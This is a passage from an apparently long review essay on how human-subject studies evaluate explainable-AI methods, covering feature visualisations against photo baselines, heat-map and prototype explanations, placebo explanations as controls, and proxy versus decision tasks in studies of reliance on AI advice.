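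The result has been replicated, but only by overlapping teams. In an online repeat with 260 people, accuracy was 65% with synthetic images and 84% with photos. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then collected over 130,000 responses on nine networks and found photos more helpful for every network on which they tested both kinds of image.

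### How the baseline decides the verdict

If Olah and colleagues had run the first experiment themselves and compared the results only with guessing, they would have got the same 82% for synthetic images and could have reported a clear success.

| Compared with | Correct answers in 100 | With synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 82 | 32 more |
| Nine photos for each extreme | 92 | 82 | 10 fewer |

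Both comparisons are accurate. The comparison with guessing shows that synthetic images contain useful information about the unit. But participants made 18 mistakes with synthetic images and only 8 with photos, so someone who has to choose one or the other should choose the photos. Neither comparison measures the effect of adding synthetic images to photos, which a researcher who can easily display both would need to know.

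Even the 50% baseline is questionable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task on two of the networks from 2023 but replaced the most exciting reference photos with photos from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. This works much like a placebo explanation, except that participants still saw the least exciting photos. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out the photo that resembled the least exciting ones. The 2023 study had ranked ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, by 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and more than 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

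The photo baseline is also open to objection. The reference photos and the correct answer both came from the photos that activated the unit most, so participants might have matched them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test on natural photos is fair because people mostly want to know how a network handles them. That justifies the choice of test, but it does not show that people who passed it understood the unit.

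In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also chose test photos that were slightly less extreme, at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy then fell sharply when the explanations were photos, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Photos are the better of the two explanations, but they seem to give people only a limited understanding of what a unit does.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photo

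Olah and colleagues' main argument was about causes, which the two-choice task does not test directly. Several reviewers and listeners raised this with Borowski's team. In response, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photo that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants picked the copy they thought would still excite the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

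Five groups of 50 crowd workers did the task with different reference images.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photos, five photos with four synthetic images, or nine photos blurred except for one key patch | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives did. A simple rule that ignores the unit, picking the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the photo, scored 63%. The group with five photos and four synthetic images, the closest test of what synthetic images add to photos, did no better than the group with photos alone.

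This tie is weaker evidence against feature visualisation than the earlier result, where it did worse, because the task may have been too hard for any reference images to make much difference. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, although they had designed it. The squares were fixed at 40% of the photo's width, which in many photos is too large to separate an eye from the face around it. The study found no sign of the causal insight that Olah and colleagues expected, but a finer test might find some.

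### Heat maps and prototypes

The explanations above describe single units. Users more often want to know why a network gave a particular photo a particular label. A heat map colours the regions that mattered most to the label. GradCAM produces heat maps for existing networks. BagNet is a network designed to be understandable. It computes the evidence for each label from small patches of the photo, adds it up and outputs the label with the highest total, so its heat map shows the evidence it used.

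Prototype networks instead compare parts of a photo with parts of photos from their training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It turns a photo into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers. During training it learns prototypes, which are lists of the same kind, and each prototype takes its picture from the nearest patch in a training photo. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) sets out, the network then slides each prototype over the grid of a new photo and calculates the squared distance at every cell. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity. The score for a species c is

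score(c) = Σ w(c, p) · s(p)

where s(p) is the similarity of the best match for prototype p and w(c, p) is a learned weight. If a bird's head matches a cardinal's crest with a similarity of 4 and its face matches a cardinal's beak with 3, and both weights are 1, these two matches add 7 to the score for "cardinal".

Chen and colleagues compare this to how an ornithologist would explain identifying a bird. The comparison describes the form of the calculation, but it does not show that people see the resemblances the network computes or can use them to catch its mistakes.

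### A common test for different explanations

Heat maps and sets of prototypes are hard to compare by looking at them, so *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) gave people the same task with each type of explanation. The team tested GradCAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. No one on the team had created any of the four. They recruited 950 crowd workers, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most of the tests used photos of birds, which few participants could identify, and the team hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

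In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Explanation and photos | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
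| GradCAM, general photos | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, general photos | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. If a model were right on 80 of 100 bird photos, a user who judged its predictions as the GradCAM group did would accept about 58 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones, and reject 22 correct ones and 7 wrong ones. About 23% of the rejected predictions would be wrong, hardly more than the 20% the user would find by checking predictions at random.

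In the distinction task, participants saw four possible labels for the same photo, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model was right about a bird, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, GradCAM users chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, though in 53.6% of cases they could identify which label the model had predicted. GradCAM's heat maps gave participants some help in identifying the model's prediction but almost no help in judging whether it was right.

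Kim and colleagues attribute the results of the agreement task to confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it. The evidence does not quite establish this. Three of the six figures for wrong predictions (53.6%, 55.2% and 57.6%) are compatible with an even split, given how much participants varied. More importantly, no group judged predictions without explanations. The team left out this baseline because, with the labels hidden, it would have contained no relevant information. This is a good reason in the distinction task, where people without information would score about 25%. But in the agreement task, people without information might still say "correct" 60% of the time because they expect computers to be right. In that case, the explanations would have failed to reduce people's trust in wrong predictions but would not have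 caused it.

The interpretation is still plausible, because Bansal and colleagues did include a group without explanations and found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Whatever the cause, the small gaps in the table show that these explanations were poor at exposing errors.

Participants still liked the explanations, saying that a model without them would need to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would use it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Taking part in a study about explanations may have encouraged this answer. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores.

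The network's similarity scores also differed from people's ratings. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. An explanation of the form "this looks like that" is weak if the person reading it doesn't see the resemblance.

### Replies from the methods' developers

Supporters of feature visualisation can fairly say that the two-choice task tests only some uses of the method. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation would never give a satisfactory understanding "by itself" and saw it as one tool among several. They wanted to study how units work together and how features develop during training, for which a fixed set of photos is less flexible. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) likewise present it as a complement to research on circuits, the paths information takes through a network. They say feature visualisation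 identifies the information that circuits locate. Borowski and colleagues agree that their task does not test other uses, such as comparing networks.

These uses are real, but they need their own tests. A team could ask researchers to work out what a circuit does, using either photos alone or photos and synthetic images. The team could then check the researchers' conclusions by altering the circuit. Until someone does this, the argument only explains why feature visualisation might be useful despite the results.

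*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE's test of prototypes differs from the models' own process, because it sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values. It also objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Kim and colleagues did simplify a lot. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions about a photo, which pilot participants found overwhelming, so the team showed people the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. A bird expert with more time might get more out of the complete version, but if ordinary users cannot cope with it, that is also a finding about the method.

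In *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), two of ProtoPNet's creators, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin, helped to change the method so that it shows several training patches for each prototype. A single patch leaves people guessing whether the network matched its colour, its shape or something else, whereas several let them look for what the patches have in common. Borowski and colleagues had similarly found, in a study of units, that nine reference images helped people more than one did.

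### Newer methods and their baselines

Newer feature visualisations look much more natural, but their developers have mostly compared them with other synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO, a method from 2023, in which 174 people did a version of the covered-photo task. People who saw MACO's images did better than those who saw images made with Olah and colleagues' method. The other comparison group saw no images, so the study does not show whether MACO's images help more than photos do.

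The question is more pressing for VITAL, in which Görgün and colleagues adjust a synthetic image until the activations it produces in the network are distributed like those of real photos, usually the ones that activate the unit most. Anyone who uses VITAL must already have these photos and could show them instead of the synthetic image. But the methods they name as rivals all generate synthetic images.

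For each feature, Colin and colleagues showed all 377 participants a synthetic MACO image together with nine photos and heat maps of those photos. Participants then either clicked where the feature would appear in a new photo or described it in words. Neither task can be answered by elimination, which had distorted the older task. Because everyone saw the MACO image, the study cannot show whether it added anything. Three of the four authors had also co-written the paper that introduced MACO, although the study compares networks rather than explanation methods. Participants were most confident about the features of the network DINOv2, but it came last in the clicking task.

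Papers on prototypes now accept some of the criticism. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, say that existing prototypes tend to be repetitive, and offer a method that learns more distinct ones. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes using prototypes from being interpretable, since a network can rely on prototypes that mean nothing to a person. *Tell me why* (2025), which presents another prototype-based classifier, acknowledges that judging the classifier's value in a clinic would take a complex user study with protocols like HIVE. Its own study checked only whether the examples for each prototype belonged together.

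Weak baselines remain a problem. *ProDG* (2026) generates prototypes without access to the training data. In its user study, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the photo. They also chose between an explanation built from the classes the network found most likely and one built from random classes. For a photo of a bird, an explanation that refers to birds should easily beat one that refers to trucks. A win would show that the prototypes contain some information about the photo, much as beating 50% did for synthetic images, but not that they help more than a few photos of the predicted class would.

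## Explanations with no content as a control condition

The nine photos were a demanding baseline because they gave people real information. Researchers can use a placebo explanation, which has no information, to measure how much people respond simply to being given an explanation. The idea comes from a social psychology experiment conducted decades before explainable AI.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

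In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, and others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

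| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit if the request has the usual form, and think about the reason only when the favour takes more effort.

The famous effect is a difference of five people, 14 instead of 9. The published test was significant, but it combined both groups that heard a reason. Comparing only the empty reason with no reason gives P ≈ 0.08 on Fisher's exact test. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) gives the 33-point difference a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is weaker, with an estimate of 33 points and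 a standard error of 19.

Replications have given mixed results. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) found that people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were listening to the reason. Two of Folkes's studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 result, although the wording differed. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

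Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. In that study, the empty reason had a substantial effect (0.67 standard deviations), but the researchers excluded 34 of 163 participants. Looser replications found effects of roughly 0.15 to 0.43. An empty reason may well help someone get a small favour, but these results are weak evidence that people will accept an empty explanation from an AI system.

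### Empty explanations in a diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of a meal recommendation app with no algorithm behind it. They randomly divided 30 people with a background in IT into three groups of ten. Each participant planned meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch.

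One group saw no explanations. The placebo group read, for example, that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The group with real explanations read that the algorithm used these details to calculate her calorie and nutrition needs, and saw how certain the recommendation was.

| Participants (of 10) who | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
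| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| believed that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| felt that they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because the groups were so small. The rise in trust from 2 to 9 is still too large to attribute to chance (P ≈ 0.005). It is much less certain that the placebo worked as well as the real explanations. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after the placebo, and a difference of that size could easily go undetected in groups of ten.

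The placebo explanation also had some content, a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise, which the group without explanations did not see, rather than to the presence of an explanation.

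### Random scores against real ones

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used a placebo in a much larger experiment that measured decisions. They based the task on the LIME study in which crowd workers chose between two text classifiers.

The 796 crowd workers each made ten choices between two models that predicted the nightly price of an Airbnb listing. The team trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The correct choice was the New York model, which was more accurate on new listings from New York. For each choice, workers saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, and a bar chart of the features that most influenced each model's predictions.

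Each participant saw only one kind of chart, which showed SHAP scores, the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model, or random numbers as a placebo. Some participants saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with eight more, such as the type of room. Guessing would be correct half the time.

| Correct choices (%) | 19 features | Eight more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
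| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP scores | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Participants who saw random numbers, which could not help them choose, were still right 60.2% of the time with the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That rule would be right for six of ten listings with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller one, which almost exactly matches the placebo results.

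The explanations look less useful when compared with the placebo instead of with guessing. With the larger set, SHAP beat guessing by 19.5 points but the placebo by only 9.3. Ridge weights were only 3.3 points worse than guessing but 13.5 points worse than the placebo, so they may have drawn people away from the error figures, which were a better guide. Over both sets, SHAP beat the placebo by 6.8 points, while lasso was 0.6 points worse than the placebo and ridge 3.9 points worse. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

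Even SHAP's advantage may not come entirely from its scores, because different charts explained different models. With the larger set, the New York and Los Angeles models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings. The ridge models' scores were much closer, at 0.61 and 0.46, so those models may have been harder to tell apart. The placebo comparison isolates the effect of SHAP's scores only if the placebo group was choosing between the same two models as the SHAP group. Each set also had only ten listings, and the listing people saw affected their answers more than the chart did.

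### Satisfaction with empty and useful explanations

Two studies from late 2025 tested whether people learn from explanations and whether their satisfaction reflects what they learned. Both compared placebo explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information people can use in new cases. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over their lifetime. Everyone saw the best age after each of ten practice cases. A third also read a placebo explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. Another third read why, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without explanations.

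In the test, people's answers were wrong by an average of 2.87 years with no explanations, 3.05 years after the placebo and 2.52 years after actionable explanations. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group (P = 0.003) but not significantly better than the group without explanations (P = 0.07). It earned significantly larger bonuses than both. The paper describes the placebo and no explanation as equivalent because their difference was reliably less than half a year. Half a year is a loose standard, since the benefit of actionable explanations over none was only 0.35 years.

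Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent after placebo and actionable explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction), so satisfaction may reflect how easy participants found the task rather than how good the explanation was.

The team's earlier chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had 108 crowd workers practise puzzles with an AI agent that recommended moves. The placebo explanation for one move was that the move was the most advantageous, while the actionable explanation was that it attacked the king and rook at once. Workers scored higher by being fast and making few mistakes.

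| Explanations during practice | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

In the test, the actionable group again beat the placebo group (P = 0.02) but did not beat the group without explanations. The placebo group's steep drop is harder to interpret, because some of it could reflect who remained in the analysis. Before comparing scores, the team removed 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, slow or full of mistakes, which left 70 people in the test compared with 102 in practice.

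Neither study found a significant difference in satisfaction between placebo and actionable explanations, so these ratings, like those in Hase and Bansal's study, were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Shymanski and colleagues predicted both times that the placebo would make people more satisfied than no explanation, but it did not. For the chess study, they suggest that explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The large effect on trust in the diet app therefore does not seem to extend to every rating.

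### What a placebo arm identifies

A study can separate the effects of the AI, the presence of an explanation and the explanation's content by randomly assigning people to four groups, or arms. Suppose the bank does this with its loan officers. The placebo is a box the same size as the real explanation, but it says only that the score takes the applicant's finances into account. The percentages in this example are invented.

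| What the officers see | Correct decisions | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Application only | 70% | |
| Application and score | 80% | 10 points |
| Application, score and placebo | 82% | 2 points |
| Application, score and three features | 83% | 1 point |

The score adds 10 points, and the explanation adds another 3 (83 − 80). The placebo also adds 2 of those 3 points, perhaps because officers pause to read the box and look at the application again. Only the remaining 1 point comes from the information about the three features.

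A study with only the top and bottom rows would find a 13-point gain whether the features contributed all of it or none. Adding the second row, as *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) did in a test of rules from Anchors, separates the AI's effect from the explanation's. It still doesn't show whether any effect of the explanation comes from its content or just from its presence.

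The placebo is especially useful when participants know the developers. The officers' goodwill towards a new screen largely cancels out if both groups see a new box, but not if only one group does.

Participants' belief that an AI is helping them may also account for some of the 10 points from the score. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who thought an AI system was helping them tell letters apart gathered information faster and changed how they responded, even though the system was a sham. The four-arm design does not remove this effect, but the effect should be similar in the three groups that see the score.

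Smaller differences need far larger studies. If officers' accuracy typically varies by 10 points around the average, a study needs about 10 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, about 175 per group for 3 points, and almost 1,600 per group for 1 point. A bank with 200 loan officers could not measure the difference in the last row of the table, and a null result there would be little evidence about the features.

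### Placebos that help or harm

A placebo that lowers performance makes the real explanation look better. Suppose loan officers are right 80% of the time with the score alone, 76% with the score and a placebo, and 80% with the score and the features that explain it. The real explanation beats the placebo by 4 points but doesn't improve on the score alone. A team that compared only the last two groups would report a benefit that officers wouldn't get in practice, so the study still needs a group that sees only the score.

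Participants may see through the placebo and then trust the AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with plausible but bogus explanations than when it came with none. A placebo that has this effect is no longer a neutral control. At the bank, an officer who reads the same empty sentence forty times will surely notice, and may wonder whether the score is worthless too.

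Random feature scores are harder to spot because they look exactly like real ones, but the information they give is false. If the bank's placebo shows long employment as raising an applicant's risk, an officer may distrust a sound score or learn something untrue about the model. In an image classification study by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Shymanski and colleagues therefore consider random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Researchers can still use random scores to test the narrower question of whether people do better with the correct scores than with wrong ones.

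Researchers can also show each participant an explanation written for a different case, which keeps the usual length and style. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with explanations written by a language model. Participants judged the size of a model's error, and all of them could see SHAP scores and other figures. They were right 45.0% of the time without the text, 45.8% with text about another case and 47.9% with the correct text. These differences were well within chance. Confidence rose by a similar amount with either text, though only the rise with the correct text was clearly significant. Swapped explanations would work less well at the bank, where an officer would notice if the text mentioned missed payments that are not in the application.

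A placebo can also contain too much information. If the bank's box named debt, missed payments and employment without giving their scores, officers would learn which features the model uses. The placebo group would then get some of the explanation's benefit, and the comparison would understate the content's value.

Developers who write the placebo for a test of their own method can bias the result in either direction, most obviously by making the placebo confusing. An outsider could write the placebo instead, or the team could publish its text before the study and run a pilot. The pilot would ask people whether the placebo seems like a genuine explanation and whether it tells them anything new.

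### Placebos where decisions are real

A placebo in a live system can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as loan applicants. Random scores could lead a loan officer to refuse a loan for a reason that the bank made up. An empty but true sentence is less troubling because it withholds a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated, but it can still do harm if it makes officers trust a wrong score. Eiband and colleagues worry that companies could use placebo explanations deliberately to win users' trust.

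Researchers can avoid harm to applicants by using past cases with known outcomes or by recording the officer's final decision before showing any experimental material. Other researchers have shown random and irrelevant explanations to professional fraud analysts.

The bank should also be honest with the officers. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which tested sham AI help with word puzzles, participants learned about all the conditions in advance, as is standard in medical studies. The bank could tell officers that some of them will see explanations with no useful information, and reveal afterwards who did. This warning makes officers more likely to look for the placebo and recognize it, so the bank should ask them at the end, before the reveal, which version they think they had.

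## Nutrition advice and the gap between predicting the AI and deciding well

A placebo group can show whether an explanation's content matters, but the answer also depends on what researchers ask people to do with the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed two groups the same meals and nearly the same explanations but gave them different tasks. One group predicted what an AI would say about a meal, which is a proxy task. The other group judged the meal with the AI's advice. The groups preferred different explanations.

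### Similar meals or a list of ingredients

Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could make it right on 18 plates and wrong on 6.

One type of explanation showed four photos of plates that the AI had categorised as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call it inductive, because people have to work out what the plates have in common. The other type listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers call it deductive, because it is meant to give the general rules behind the answer, although people saw only the ingredients.

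Everyone who saw explanations got example photos for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. Either type could reveal a mistake. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a careful participant could notice that the example photos showed the wrong food. When it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon.

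### Predicting the AI's answer

In the first online study, 183 crowd workers were shown the explanation and the plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answers. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. On plates where the AI was wrong, their predictions were right 40% of the time with examples and 41% with lists.

Participants preferred the examples. They rated their trust in the AI at 3.55 out of 5 with examples and 3.40 with lists (P = 0.02). When they had to choose, 58% trusted the AI with examples more and 62% would rather use it. 61% said the lists took more thought.

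The tie at 64% is hard to interpret. The AI was right on 18 of the 24 plates, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%. Participants did worse than that with both types of explanation, so possibly neither taught them much about the AI.

### Making the decision

In the second study, 102 crowd workers judged the same plates without knowing the true fat content. The 18 with no AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for the 19 who saw only the AI's answer and 74% for the 65 who also saw explanations.

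The AI's answer therefore added 22 points and the explanations another 6. Buçinca and colleagues report the 6-point gain as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but their test treated the 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If differences between participants accounted for a tenth of the variation, as in the earlier loan example, P would be about 0.2. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 75%, slightly more than the people who saw explanations.

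The comparison between the two explanations is sounder because it compares each of the 65 people with themselves. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 78% of the time with examples and 81% with lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with lists (P = 0.01). Over all 24 plates, a person shown examples instead of lists would catch about one more of the AI's six errors but make perhaps half a mistake more on the other 18 plates.

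These participants preferred the lists, even though they corrected fewer of the AI's errors with them. Their trust averaged 3.68 with lists and 3.44 with examples, and 68% found the AI with lists more helpful.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online studies with almost identical set-ups and reported the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Thinking aloud

Eleven people, mostly graduate students, then made the same decisions as participants in the second study, but in person and while describing their thoughts. However, their opinions matched those of participants in the first study. Eight preferred the examples, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand.

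The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them, as the prediction task had. That is plausible, but these were different people with a researcher present, and a split of eight to three is compatible with no preference. Participants also agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples, which is the opposite of the online result and odd if they were examining the examples more closely.

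| Measure | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding (65 people) | Deciding while thinking aloud (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Examples (58%) | Lists (65%) | Examples (9 of 11) |
| Preferred | Examples (62%) | Lists (63%) | Examples (8 of 11) |
| Correct overall | Tie | No clear difference | Not reported |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | No clear difference | Examples (63% against 48%) | Not reported |

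Teams could report their results accurately and still recommend different explanations, depending on which study they ran and what they measured. A team that ran only the prediction study would recommend examples, because people liked them more and found them easier. A team that ran only the decision study would recommend lists if it asked for people's opinions, but examples if it counted the errors people caught. If it reported only overall accuracy, it would have no reason to choose either.

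The opinions from the proxy task happened to favour the design that helped people catch more errors, even though the paper's title calls proxy tasks misleading. The proxy task's performance measure was less useful because it did not reveal the 15-point difference.

### Why people skip explanations

Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks direct people's attention differently. People predicting the AI's answer need to study the explanation, so they will prefer one that takes little effort. People judging a meal can simply accept the advice. If the ingredient list looks like hard work, they may skip it, follow the AI and miss its error. They may even trust the AI more because its explanation looks demanding.

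The study does not test this directly. Participants reported their mental effort only in the prediction task, and the study did not measure whether they read the explanations. The tasks also differed in other ways, since only the people making predictions knew the true fat content and only those making decisions saw the AI's advice.

Later experiments from the same group give the idea some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 crowd workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. On questions the AI got wrong, they answered correctly 49% of the time without its help but only 8% of the time when its advice and explanation appeared immediately. The figure rose to 27% when people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click to see it. People who trusted the AI more did worse on these questions.

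*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used learning as a sign of attention. Participants compared the nutrients in pairs of meals and later answered new questions that depended on the same facts. People who had seen a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who had only been told whether their answers were right. People who saw only the explanation, and had to use it to reach an answer, learned more. A repeat with 270 new participants gave the same result. But people who decided first and then saw the AI's advice and explanation did not learn more, although that design was one of those that reduced blind agreement in the 2021 study. Making people decide first may lead them to rely more on their own judgment without reading the explanation more closely.

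People also don't always skip explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced agreement with wrong advice when the maze was hard, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. They had no such effect when the maze was easy. People also agreed with wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to check or a correct answer paid more.

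The nutrition results may not carry over to people who have a stake in their decisions. The decision task was closer to real use than the prediction task, but its participants were still crowd workers judging photos for a flat fee of $5. People with no stake in a task put in less effort, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans may read explanations more carefully, or may skip them because many other applications are waiting.

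### The developer's choice of measure

Buçinca and colleagues were not promoting either type of explanation. Developers who are promoting one also choose the task and can pick from many measures. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists measures including trust, usefulness, speed and performance. More than two dozen of the studies it reviewed measured usefulness, but only two measured reliance, meaning whether users were willing to hand control to the AI.

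Opinions are the easiest to collect, because the team does not need cases with known answers or a model with known errors, but they tend to be too favorable. In the nutrition decision study, people who saw explanations said they trusted the AI more, got more help from it and understood it better than people who saw only its answer did, while the gain in accuracy was doubtful. Professional fraud analysts have also become more confident without making better decisions.

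A typical example is *MetaExplainer* (2025), which introduces a system that produces several types of explanation. More than 90% of the study's 20 participants responded positively when asked whether the system helped them trust the AI and whether it satisfied their curiosity, but only 67% did when asked whether it met their overall needs. One of the paper's tables counts neutral answers as satisfied. The system may well be useful, but these figures cannot show whether anyone understood the AI or made a better decision.

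More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem if all the data are opinions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports that explanations raised trust by raising perceived understanding. The same people rated both, and someone who generally liked the explanations would probably rate both highly. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's ratings of explainability correlated strongly with their trust but only modestly with their accuracy.

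Ratings are still useful because people may not read an explanation they dislike, and a bank would want to know that before installing it. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task.

### Scoring a prediction

Measuring how well people predict a model takes more than marking their answers right or wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict four moves by an AI playing a game like noughts and crosses on a 36-square board. Only 10, 3 and 3 people predicted the first three moves correctly, while 80 predicted the fourth. If almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, the results cannot show whether one explanation is better than another.

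The team therefore gave partial credit. The AI assigns each possible move a value, here its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. If the AI picks move â and the participant predicts move a, the error is

loss in value = V(â) − V(a)

A simpler version counts how many places the participant's move ranks below the AI's top choice. If someone predicts the AI's second choice, the loss in rank is always 1. The loss in value was 0.011 for the first move, where the AI rated its two best options almost equally, and 0.043 for the second move, where it rated one more clearly above the other.

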